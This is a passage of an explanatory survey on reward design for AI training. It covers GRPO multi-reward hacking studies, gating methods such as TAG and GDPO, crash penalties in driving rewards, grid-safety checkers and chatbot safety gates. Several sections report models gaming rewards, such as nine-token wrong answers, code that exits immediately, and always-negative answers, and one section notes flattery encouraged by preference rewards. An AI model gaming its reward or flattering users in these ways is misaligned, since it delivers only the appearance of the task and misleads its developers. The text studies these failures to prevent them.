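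*Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026) uses AI servers' flexible power demand to help stabilise the electricity grid. Its reward includes penalties for late first tokens and late completions, and a small bonus for each request that finishes before its deadline. Like goodput, the bonus gives the system no reason to finish a request that is already late. The system could therefore neglect late requests, depending on how the penalties count requests that never finish.

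Some autoscalers treat targets as requirements instead of weighing missed targets against cost. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes one that estimates the delays for each possible number of machines and picks the cheapest option that meets the targets. It won't accept a predicted miss to save money, but it depends on accurate predictions. Hu and colleagues' results suggest leaving some slack here too, since the cheapest option that just meets a target leaves little room for error.

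### GPT-5's router

OpenAI brought routing to a mass audience in August 2025 with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, which combined a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. According to the launch text, quoted by SemiAnalysis, the router chose based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train the router on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred, and "measured correctness". After users reached their limits, ChatGPT switched them to smaller versions of the models.

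OpenAI didn't disclose the router's design, as *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes, so outsiders can't tell how it weighted these signals or whether its reward included cost. *How Does GPT-5 Work?*, a critical commentary from Where's Your Ed At, points out that the smaller models reduce OpenAI's costs. But the switch to them followed a usage limit, so it isn't evidence that the router had learned to sacrifice quality to save money.

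The published signals have some foreseeable weaknesses. When a user switches from the fast model to the reasoning model, the router gets useful evidence that it chose too weak a model, but it gets no such evidence when the user doesn't notice a mistake. At launch only paying users could pick a model manually, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, so switching revealed less about what free users wanted. Rewarding the responses users prefer could also encourage flattery, as rewarding thumbs-up votes may have done at OpenAI in April 2025. Rewarding correctness could counteract this where OpenAI can check an answer.

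Fortune (2025) reported that users complained about performance and the loss of favourite models after the launch, and that many people blamed the router. The backlash shows that users disliked the new arrangement, but it does not show that the router was optimising the wrong reward, because OpenAI had replaced the models and removed familiar choices at the same time.

Within days, users could choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes, and GPT-4o returned, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes for more*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still expected most people to want Auto. Later changes reduced the router's role further:

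| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | OpenAI tests switching sensitive and emotional conversations to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for them |
| October 2025 | An updated GPT-5 Instant takes over these conversations when the user has chosen Auto or a non-reasoning model |
| December 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan |
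| March 2026 | For paying users, automatic switching becomes an option in a settings menu |

In the September test, the subject of a message took priority over the user's choice of model. Responding to strong reactions from GPT-4o users, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that the system decided message by message, that switches were temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). Some users evidently objected to a safety measure they hadn't chosen. A router trained on their preferences might have learned to avoid these switches.

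OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT release notes* that it made the December change "to maximize choice". Free users could still select reasoning, but they now had to recognise when a question needed it, which had been the router's main job. The March option, which Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026) reproduces, let paying users keep automatic switching.

OpenAI continued to trade quality for speed within a single model. In January 2026 it shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", and it made another small cut in February. That preference can be misleading on hard questions, because people notice a delay immediately but may never notice an error that more thinking would have prevented. OpenAI said the settings balanced quality and speed based on continuing experiments, but it did not give the measurements. It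 also let users choose longer thinking. In October 2026 it took a different approach to delays with GPT-6, which can start answering while it is still thinking and add findings later.

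## Training language models on correctness plus brevity or speed

Long answers cost more to produce and keep users waiting, so developers often train a model with one reward for correctness and another for brevity or speed. In experiments published in 2026, the second reward led small models to answer in a few words and get most problems wrong. This happened partly because a popular training method rescales rewards, which can cancel the weights engineers chose.

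### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

The method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each question, training goes through these steps:

1. The model writes several answers, for example eight.
2. A program scores each answer.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score.
4. It divides the results by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. This gives each answer's *advantage*.
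5. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to their size.

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of the eight answers are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight answers have the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

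Because of the division, the scale of the reward doesn't affect the advantage. If correct answers scored 100 instead of 1, their advantage would still be 1.73. This is convenient with one reward but causes problems with several.

### Why a plain sum favours the easier reward

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, analyse a simplified case with two yes-or-no rewards, such as one for correctness and one for brevity. The model chooses among three strategies:

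- *Give up.* The answer is neither correct nor short.
- *Aim for short.* The answer is always short, and it is also correct with probability η.
- *Aim for correct.* The answer is both short and correct with the same probability η. Otherwise it is long, and correct with probability ρ.

With η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, and a reward that averages the two scores, the strategies compare as follows:

| Strategy | Correct | Short | Average reward |
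|---|---|---|---|
| Give up | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Aim for short | 10% | 100% | 0.550 |
| Aim for correct | 91% | 10% | 0.505 |

A model earns more reward by aiming for short answers than for correct ones, because aiming for short answers is the only one of the two strategies that always succeeds. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO eventually trains the model to always aim for short answers, whatever strategy it starts with. The theorem requires both η and ρ to be below 1 and the reward rule to be symmetric, meaning that swapping the two scores doesn't change the reward. The rule must also give more reward for one success than for none, and at least as much for two as for one.

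Training can be slow to shift a model from aiming for correct answers to aiming for short ones. In one calculation, the model began with a 45% chance of aiming for a correct answer and a 5% chance of aiming for a short one. Training favoured correct answers at first, but after about 10,000 updates the chance of aiming for a short answer had reached 99%.

Whether this outcome is bad depends on what the developer wants. If correctness is worth w₁ to the developer and brevity is worth w₂, aiming for correctness is better only when ρ × w₁ is greater than w₂. A developer who valued the two equally would therefore get the better strategy from a plain sum. The theorem describes a case of misweighting, because a plain sum gives a short wrong answer as much credit as a long correct one, and few developers would consider those answers equally good.

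The analysis also holds the probabilities fixed, although training is meant to improve them. A real model could learn to solve more problems, or to solve them in fewer words, before the short strategy became dominant. The theorem describes the average update, whereas real training depends on which answers the model happens to write.

### How GRPO can erase a small weight

The natural fix is to give brevity a smaller weight. But suppose that none of the eight answers to a hard question is correct and two are short. The short answers then get the same advantage at any weight:

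| Brevity weight | Reward for a short answer | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage of a short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.2165 | 1.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.0433 | 1.73 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.00433 | 1.73 |

Training encourages these two short wrong answers as much as it encouraged the two correct answers in the earlier example. A smaller weight shrinks the rewards and their spread by the same factor, so dividing the rewards by their spread cancels the change.

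One correct answer restores the weight's effect. If one of the other six answers is long but correct, and the weights are 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, that answer gets an advantage of 2.62. The short wrong answers get −0.13, so training slightly discourages them.

The danger therefore depends on how often the model gets a question wrong eight times in a row. If it has a 50% chance of being right each time, this happens on about one in 256 questions. If it has a 10% chance, this happens on 43% of questions, so no single weight suits a mixture of easy and hard questions.

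Li and colleagues calculated which weights are safe when no answer can be both short and correct. If the model succeeds at least 75% of the time when it aims for a correct answer, any brevity weight below the correctness weight is safe. If it succeeds 30% of the time and already aims mostly for short answers, even a brevity weight one thousandth of the correctness weight is too large.

Without the division by the standard deviation, any brevity weight below 30% of the correctness weight is safe at a 30% success rate. Li and colleagues trained language models this way, but only with equal weights, so they didn't test whether a small brevity weight would have worked.

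### Nine-token answers

In their main experiments, Li and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B models (1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters) on hard maths problems. An answer earned the brevity reward if it was under 200 tokens.

The table shows the larger model's results on new problems. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four answers is correct. The last row shows results for the researchers' own proposal, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), which gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct.

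| Reward used in training | Pass@4 | Mean length in tokens | Answers both correct and short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 11.8% |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 0.220 | 9 | 20.7% |
| Correctness 0.9, brevity 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 20.0% |
| TAG | 0.581 | 175 | 33.2% |

With either weighted sum, the model stopped showing its working and just stated a number. When asked for the remainder of 46⁹²⁵ divided by 21, the smaller model, trained with equal weights, gave a wrong answer in eight tokens. The smaller model's pass@4 was 0.481 with correctness alone, 0.138 with equal weights, 0.202 with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.453 with TAG.

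The larger model's nine-token answers were still correct about a fifth of the time. That seems high for guesswork, so the model may have been solving some problems without writing out the steps. Both weighted sums also produced more answers that were correct and under 200 tokens than training on correctness alone did. They succeeded by that narrow measure, but sacrificed every problem that needed a longer solution.

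The experiments also limited each answer to 512 tokens. The untrained model's answers averaged 497 tokens, which suggests that many were cut off before they reached a conclusion. That would explain much of the model's very low score. It would also explain why answers became shorter even when correctness was the only reward, since an unfinished answer can't be marked correct. The correctness reward therefore probably favored shorter answers even before the brevity reward was added.

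Once the model had collapsed to short answers, removing the brevity reward didn't help. In another version, the software adjusted the brevity weight to keep at least half of the answers short. When the share of short answers rose above half, the weight fell to zero within about twenty updates, and training continued on correctness alone. The larger model still finished with nine-token answers and a pass@4 of 0.222. By then it was presumably writing too few long answers for GRPO to reinforce.

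### Fast programs that don't work

Li and colleagues then trained the models to write programs. A program earned the correctness reward if it passed every test, and the speed reward if it used less than 60 milliseconds of processor time on each test. These are the larger model's results on 185 new problems:

| Reward used in training | Pass@4 | Mean running time | Correct and faster than the human solution |
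|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.459 | 383 ms | 11.3% |
| Correctness only | 0.593 | 486 ms | 16.4% |
| Correctness and speed, equal weights | 0.350 | 63 ms | 20.1% |
| TAG | 0.595 | 434 ms | 21.5% |

The running times include wrong programs, which can be fast because they do very little. Training on correctness alone made the average program slower, probably because more programs did the work the problem required. The last column is therefore a better measure of useful speed. TAG is only slightly ahead of the plain sum in that column, and its main advantage is that it solved far more problems.

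The smaller model's pass@4 was 0.325 when trained on correctness alone, 0.096 with the plain sum, and 0.355 with TAG. But only 9.9% of its correct programs beat the human solution with TAG, compared with 10.3% with correctness alone.

In a stricter test, programs earned the speed reward only if they finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did. When the rewards were simply added together, 98% of the smaller model's programs and 91% of the larger model's exited immediately. The smaller model solved none of the problems.

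### A weighting that worked on only one model

Li and colleagues also built an obviously flawed reward that gave credit for any negative final answer, although only about 5% of the maths problems had a negative solution. With equal weights, both models learned to give negative answers almost every time, and their pass@4 fell to 0.026 and 0.041.

With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger model gave negative answers 4% of the time and had a pass@4 of 0.616, close to the 0.634 it reached with correctness alone. The smaller model gave negative answers 99.9% of the time and had a pass@4 of 0.040. The researchers tried five weights for negative answers on the smaller model, from 0.1 to 0.5, and it collapsed with all of them, though later with the smaller weights.

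Before training, the larger model got 4.8% of answers right and the smaller model got 6.8%, so the larger model didn't start with an advantage. It may have learned to solve problems quickly enough that fewer groups contained no correct answer. But there is only one result for each model, so luck could also have played a part. Either way, an engineer who tested the reward weights on the larger model and reused them on the smaller one would have ruined the smaller model.

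Accuracy can also collapse late in training. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with equal reward weights, kept up with its correctness-only counterpart for most of the run but finished with only 4.4% of answers correct, compared with the counterpart's 70.8%.

The brevity reward sometimes did less damage. With a higher limit of 512 tokens for a short answer, the same 30-billion-parameter model fluctuated and ended at 57.9% correct. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the plain sum, gave answers that fit within the 128-token limit but still contained some reasoning.

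### Trust-Anchored Gating

TAG picks one reward as the *anchor* and ignores the others unless an answer earns it. With correctness as the anchor and brevity as the only other reward, the formula is

reward = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

where λ sets how much brevity matters. Li and colleagues mostly used λ = 1, which gives 0 for a wrong answer of any length, 0.5 for a long correct answer and 1 for a short correct one. If all eight answers are wrong, they all score 0 and the short ones get no advantage. Li and colleagues prove that in their simplified case, GRPO with this reward always ends up aiming for correct, for any positive λ, as long as η is below 1 and ρ is above 0.

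But the gate doesn't make λ a reliable control, because GRPO still divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight answers are correct, seven are short and one is long. The long one gets an advantage of −2.65 whether λ is 1 or 0.01, so training strongly discourages a correct answer for being long. When the researchers varied λ from 0.25 to 4 on the smaller model, accuracy stayed between 25.4% and 28.2%, compared with 31.0% for correctness alone. This insensitivity helps if λ is hard to choose, but it also means that lowering λ may not recover the lost accuracy.

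Llama models lost more accuracy. On an easier set of problems, two of them answered 76.6% correctly after training on correctness alone, but 65.7% and 62.7% with TAG and a brevity reward.

The gate also doesn't stop a model from writing short wrong answers. With TAG, 39% of the smaller Qwen model's answers were short and wrong, while 16% were short and correct. The short wrong answers earned no reward, but the model seems to have learned to be brief even on problems it couldn't solve. A lucky guess also earns twice as much as a long correct solution. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a reward that checks only the final answer can encourage guessing and made-up reasoning.

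#### Choosing the anchor

To choose the anchor, Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 updates. They then measure how unlikely the original model would have been to produce each copy's answers, averaged over tokens. The reward that changed the model least becomes the anchor. They reason that a reward with an easy shortcut will push the model into behaviour it almost never showed before, such as answering every problem with the same negative number.

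This method picked correctness as the anchor in every case. On Qwen3-4B, the measured change was 1.01 for correctness and 4.18 for brevity. The result depends on which answers are used, because the original model almost never writes the strange answers that reveal a shortcut. When the researchers measured the change on the original model's answers instead, brevity scored 0.15 and correctness 0.68, which would have made brevity the anchor.

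Testing two rewards adds about 15% to the compute for a main maths run, if each item takes a similar amount. Each trial run used 300 batches of 32, compared with 500 batches of 256 in each main run.

A small change doesn't prove that a reward is important, though. A reward for writing in English would hardly change a model that already does so, and the procedure might make that reward the anchor. Developers who know that correctness matters most can choose it as the anchor themselves. TAG also has only one anchor, so it leaves open how to handle two essential goals, and it relies on the anchor being a good measure.

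#### Earlier and simpler gates

Other developers had already used similar gates. *FrogNano* (2026), for example, describes a coding agent that receives a reward of 1 for a successful run of up to N tokens and 1 − α ln(n/N) for a longer successful run of n tokens. Failed runs get no length penalty, so the agent gains nothing by failing quickly. *ERR+* (2026) uses a one-sided version, in which a wrong answer can lose reward for being longer than the others in its group but can't gain any for being shorter.

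A gate can still fail if it penalises length too harshly. In *ExpThink* (2026), a model learned to write very short answers when long correct answers scored zero, the same as wrong ones. Raising the score for long correct answers to 0.3 restored only part of the lost accuracy. Li and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they rewarded only answers that were both correct and short. Qwen3-4B again finished with nine-token answers, and its pass@4 was 0.219. A gate needs to give a clear reward for correct answers even when they are long.

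### Normalising each reward separately

Two other methods keep the weighted sum but rescale earlier, dividing each reward by its own standard deviation before adding the rewards.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different fault in GRPO, in which the reward with the widest spread dominates. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the combined advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, so the model mostly learns from the second. With MO-GRPO, both correlations are 0.71.

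The researchers tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. With ordinary GRPO, the model learned to answer in English, because the readability score penalised difficult Japanese words and English text contained none. A language model judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the model was trained with MO-GRPO.

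But repairing the readability measure worked nearly as well. In translations into Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO-trained model's answers weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. After the researchers added a large penalty for using the wrong language, those rates fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and the judge preferred the trained models to the original at similar rates, 71.5% and 74.0%. Much of the original failure therefore came from a bad measure, and the wide spread of that measure's scores made the failure worse.

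MO-GRPO didn't prevent the collapse in Li and colleagues' experiments. With the brevity reward, Qwen3-4B again gave nine-token answers, and its pass@4 was 0.217. This is expected on hard questions, because if all eight answers are wrong and two are short, correctness adds nothing and the short answers get an advantage of 1.73, as before. MO-GRPO corrects for rewards with different spreads, but here the problem was that one reward was much easier to earn. Ichihara and colleagues warn that their equal weighting suits only goals of equal importance.

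#### GDPO keeps the weights

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a related method that the chip company NVIDIA developed. They object that GRPO discards information. If one of two answers earns no reward and the other earns one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second answer earns two rewards. GDPO rescales each reward separately, so the advantages in the second case are twice as large.

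GDPO then multiplies each rescaled reward by its weight, adds them up, and rescales the totals across the whole batch of questions. Rescaling across the batch keeps the effect of a small weight small. Take weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity again. If all eight answers to a question are wrong and two are short, each short answer gets 0.1 × 1.73 = 0.17 before the final step. If two of eight answers to another question are correct and none are short, each correct answer gets 0.9 × 1.73 = 1.56. The final step divides both totals by the same number, so the reward for the correct answers stays nine times as large.

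The argument about erased weights therefore doesn't apply to GDPO in the same form. Li and colleagues cite GDPO but didn't test it, and their results for MO-GRPO, which had no weights, can't substitute for a test of GDPO.

GDPO's weights still had less effect than one might expect. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on maths with a reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often answers ran over, and only at 0.25 was there a clear effect. They concluded that a model tends to learn the easier reward first, whatever the weights. They then tried a gate that gave credit for length only to correct answers. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition:

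| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length credit for every answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length credit for every answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length credit for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length credit for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The gate improved accuracy with both methods but also increased the number of answers over the limit. Only GDPO with the gate did better than the untrained model. This test has just 30 problems, so a gap of four or five points is little more than one problem. On four other maths tests, GDPO with the gate beat GRPO with the gate by 0.2 to 3 points.

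Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler method, dropping the division by the standard deviation. In a task where models had to call software tools, this raised the correctness reward about as much as GDPO did, but none of the model's test answers had the required format, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO and 81% for GDPO.

#### What else changes a weight

*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that rescaling each reward separately changes what the weights mean. GDPO in effect divides each weight by the reward's standard deviation on each question. A reward that rarely varies therefore counts for more where it does vary. The effect is moderate with eight answers and a yes-or-no reward, where a reward that one answer earns counts about 1.5 times as much as one that four answers earn.

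Correlated rewards also reinforce each other. Suppose the accuracy and length rewards are rescaled to unit variance, with weights of 1 and 0.3 and a correlation of 0.5. The length reward's covariance with the combined score is then 0.3 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.8, far more than its weight suggests. A gate creates this kind of correlation because it sets the length reward to zero whenever the answer is wrong.

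Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove the overlap between rewards mathematically. In training with three rewards, their method earned 3.8% more reward than GDPO, but it was slightly less accurate on new problems. When two rewards are strongly correlated, the correction can turn the smaller weight negative. With weights of 1 and 0.3, this happens at correlations above 0.55. In one maths experiment, the model's score for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13 because training was pushing it down.

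Ordinary GRPO divides the combined reward by its standard deviation, so changing the weight on one reward also changes the influence of the others. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.2, brevity has a weight of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two are uncorrelated. Correctness then has an effective weight of 0.96. If an engineer doubles the weight on brevity, the effective weight of correctness falls to 0.87. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) found that this made it harder to hold models to fixed limits, such as safety limits, and that rescaling each reward separately gave steadier results.

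### From synthetic rewards to production training

Li and colleagues designed their second rewards to be easy to earn. This gave them good control, because they knew which behaviour each reward encouraged and whether a correct answer could earn it. But no company would deliberately reward negative answers, so the experiments can't show how often commercial training goes wrong in this way.

Several choices made collapse more likely. The problems were hard for the models, the brevity limit was strict, and a 199-token answer earned no less reward than a nine-token answer. The main runs also had no penalty for drifting from the original model. A small penalty didn't prevent the collapse, and a penalty a hundred times larger left the models barely better than before training.

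Liu and colleagues' experiments are closer to ordinary practice because their 4,000-token limit leaves room to reason. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B quickly learned to stay within the limit, and its correctness score fell early in training. The score recovered and kept rising with GDPO, whereas with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 updates. This failure is much milder than nine-token answers, but it shows that a sensible length reward can also work against correctness.

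A gate needs a reliable test of the main goal. Such tests exist for maths problems and programs, but not for many chatbot requests, such as the request for an opinion on a business plan in the earlier GPT-4o example. A developer could use a reward model's score as the test, but the gate would then let through any bad answer that scored highly enough.

Developers can check for this failure with little effort by tracking correctness separately from the total reward, counting how many groups contain no correct answer, and reading some of the shortest outputs. The total alone would have hidden the problem in Li and colleagues' runs. On Qwen3-4B with equal weights, the model that gave nine-token answers had an average reward of about 0.60 on new problems, while the model trained only on correctness would have scored 0.35 by the same formula.

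## Safety as a price, a gate or a limit

A weighted sum that includes safety puts a price on harm, because a large enough gain on the other measures makes up for it. Designers can instead use a gate that withholds the reward when behaviour is unsafe, set a limit on harm, or rank safety above everything else. These alternatives fail in different ways, and during training some of them again let gains on other measures make up for harm.

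### The price of a crash

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars and studied the rewards in ten of them closely. For the nine rewards where the calculation was possible, it compared the total for a trip that ends in a crash halfway with the total for leaving the car parked. Seven of the nine gave the trip with the crash a higher total. This can happen when a car earns more for the first half of a trip than it loses in the crash.

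They then worked out how often a car could crash before staying parked scored higher. If p is the chance of finishing a trip safely, driving and staying parked tie when

parked = p × success + (1 − p) × crash

where each word stands for the total reward for that outcome. The distance driven per crash at that point is

(p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × trip length

The fraction is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 is the half-trip that ends in one.

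*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) lists prices that can go into this formula. Its reward gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Suppose staying parked scores 0, and ignore the rewards for speed and progress. A car that hits another vehicle on 71% of its trips then ties with a parked car. On 10-kilometre trips, that is one crash every 9 kilometres, or every 11 if the victims are pedestrians. For the tie to come at one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about 2.5 million. (The calculation covers only these rewards, and a system can also control risk in other ways.)

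None of the nine rewards that Knox and colleagues analysed required a crash rate lower than their estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest allowed up to 2,000 times that driver's crash rate. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but neither fact comes close to explaining a gap that large.

Above the break-even crash rate, a car earns more reward by staying parked than by driving. Training may produce a car that crashes far less often than that, because crashing less usually earns more. The low crash penalty matters most when the car can't drive well, because driving still earns more than staying parked.

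A low collision penalty can be useful early in training, when the car crashes constantly and a realistic penalty may teach it never to move. *DriveMind* (2025) found that, in the systems it used for comparison, cars trained only on a collision penalty learned to stay almost still, and a fuller reward with large safety penalties often made driving too cautious. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. All eight research groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had instead adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

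### Newer driving rewards

Researchers have since added many safety terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists penalties for being close to a collision, rewards for keeping a safe gap, and a small bonus for each moment without a crash.

Some researchers now vary the penalty for a crash instead of fixing it. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) give each simulated driver a random number C between 0 and 1, and subtract C × (1 + 0.1v) from its reward for hitting another vehicle at v metres per second. Reaching a waypoint earns 0.25. At 10 metres per second, the penalty is 0.2 if C is 0.1, which is less than the reward for one waypoint. If C is 1, the penalty equals the reward for eight waypoints, and the crash also ends the drive. The low penalties are deliberate, because the researchers want a varied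 population of drivers. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), a benchmark for driving behaviour, also sets its collision penalty at random. At 10 metres per second, that penalty is between one and four times the reward for reaching a goal. With either method, someone would still have to choose the setting for a real car.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) describes a reward that stops progress from offsetting a crash. It scores driving in 3.2-second stretches. If the car crashes or leaves the drivable area by more than half a metre, the score for the whole stretch is −5. Otherwise, the formula multiplies progress by factors for things like lane position, speed and comfort, then subtracts penalties for near misses. A risky manoeuvre can still have the highest expected score if the chance of a crash is small enough.

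*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) replaces the reward with a large penalty when the car crashes. The paper reports that the car learned to drive safely even with the penalty set to zero, as long as it earned nothing after a crash. The effective penalty is then the reward the car would have earned on the rest of the drive. That may be enough to deter a crash at the start of a long trip, but the car would lose almost nothing by crashing just before the end.

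### When one number covers several limits

A system may have to respect many safety limits at once, such as the maximum load on each line of a power grid. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that operates a simulated grid by calling software tools. The grid starts with overloaded lines, which take several actions to fix. Before each action takes effect, a checker tries it on a copy of the simulation. If the checker rejects the action, the model proposes another, up to three per step.

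The researchers compared several rules for the checker. One looks at the total overload and accepts an action if

new total ≤ (1 + η) × old total

where η allows a small increase, from 0% to 20%. Their own rule, the structured check, looks at each line. It rejects any action that overloads a new line, and for each line i that is already overloaded it requires

new overloadᵢ ≤ the larger of 1.05 × old overloadᵢ and old overloadᵢ + 0.001

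Suppose two lines are overloaded by 10 units each, and an action would change the overloads to 19 and 0.1. The total falls from 20 to 19.1, so the first rule accepts the action even though it puts one line in much more danger. The structured check rejects the action, and the model has to search for a better one.

Accepting an action ends the search for that step, so a rule that accepts the first small improvement can lead the model into a state from which it makes no further progress. Zhou and colleagues call this the scalar projection trap. In one scenario, they handed the stuck grid to a conventional controller, which cleared every overload, so the grid could still recover even though the model hadn't found how.

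| Rule for accepting an action | Recoveries in three chosen scenarios | Recoveries in all 24 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Action must clear every overload | 0 of 21 | 0 of 120 |
| Total overload, best setting | 9 of 21 | 96 of 120 |
| No newly overloaded line | 20 of 21 | 113 of 120 |
| Structured check | 21 of 21 | 120 of 120 |

The three chosen scenarios exaggerate the advantage. Across all 24 scenarios, the best rule based on totals recovered the grid 80% of the time, and most of the improvement came from forbidding newly overloaded lines.

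The limit on each line matters more for safety along the way. Zhou and colleagues collected 42,410 physically unsafe actions in grids that were breaking both voltage and line limits. Rules based on a single number let through 41% to 54% of them, the rule against new overloads let through 63%, and the structured check let through none. They built this set to test the rules, so the percentages don't measure how often a model would propose such actions.

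They also prove that no single number can reproduce the structured check. For example, one grid has overloads of 20 and 0 on its two lines, and another has 9 and 9. Moving from the first to the second overloads a new line, and moving back worsens an existing overload, so the structured check forbids both moves. Any single number must rate one grid at least as good as the other, so it allows at least one of the moves.

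The proof doesn't show that the structured check is the right rule. An operator might accept two mild overloads to remove a severe one. Forbidding such exchanges could also block the only route to recovery, although the researchers found a permitted route in all 689 recoverable grids they examined with both kinds of violation. The 5% allowance can also compound, so an overload could grow by nearly half over eight steps.

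The method needs an accurate simulation of each action, and in these experiments the simulation matched the "real" grid exactly. Out of 600 scenarios, the experiments used only the 24 that needed several actions and that a conventional controller could solve. The four models were fairly small, with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The structured check worked with all of them on the grid, but one model recovered only 10 times out of 15 in a second simulation, which covered energy use in buildings.

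To train a model on the same information, Zhou and colleagues had to combine it into one number again, with weights of 0.6 for clearing overloads, 0.3 for reducing the rest and 0.3 for worsening any. Recovery without a checker rose from 77.8% to 84.4%, whereas a reward that counted only cleared overloads lowered it to 66.7%. The rise is within the margin of error, but it suggests that a more detailed score can be useful for training even if it would be unsafe as a rule for accepting actions.

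### Four policies to compare

The other ways of handling safety are easier to compare on one invented example. A company can choose among four policies for a chatbot:

| Policy | Average helpfulness | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0% |
| Cautious | 0.60 | 0.1% |
| Balanced | 0.75 | 0.5% |
| Bold | 0.90 | 2% |

With a price, the score is

helpfulness − w × share of harmful answers

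The bold policy scores highest if w is below 10, the balanced one if w is between 10 and 37.5, and the cautious one if w is between 37.5 and 600. Above 600, the chatbot refuses everything.

### Gates and switches

A safety gate gives no reward to an unsafe answer, however good it is otherwise. Ben Shoham, Harsola and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO for Financial Advice Generation*, used one to train a model that advises businesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 judged whether each recommendation would seriously harm the business and whether it met ten quality criteria, such as citing a concrete number. The reward was

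- 0 − p if the recommendation was unsafe
- (criteria met / 10) − p otherwise

where p is a penalty of up to 0.2 for overlong reasoning. Trust-Anchored Gating uses the same idea with correctness as the condition.

With the gate, quality can't make up for an unsafe recommendation, but an unsafe recommendation doesn't always score lowest. A safe one that meets a single criterion after very long reasoning scores −0.1, below an unsafe one with short reasoning. This would rarely matter for the trained model, which met 9.5 criteria on average.

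A gate also imposes only a small penalty when a policy is occasionally unsafe. Suppose the company in the example gives harmful answers a reward of 0, and these answers would otherwise be as helpful as the rest. The bold policy then averages 0.90 × 98% = 0.882 and the balanced one 0.75 × 99.5% = 0.746. The bold policy still scores higher because each harmful answer loses only the reward it would otherwise have earned.

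Ben Shoham and colleagues also checked the financial advice without relying on the judge. They matched each recommendation to a type of business action and used past records to estimate its effect on gross profit. The share of recommendations with a negative estimated effect fell from 19.4% before training to 15.5% after. The researchers call this direct evidence that the gate works, but they didn't train a model without the gate, so the ten quality criteria may explain the drop. A fall in profit is also different from the serious harm that the gate was meant to catch.

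This approach depends on the detector, Claude Opus 4.5. When the researchers had that model give advice itself, 36.2% of its recommendations had a negative estimated effect, the highest share of any model they tested. Judging advice may be easier than giving it, but the study doesn't measure how many harmful recommendations the detector missed.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chat models, does give figures for its detector. Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness and switched between them:

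- reward = safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as safety-related or the safety score was below 0.15
- reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

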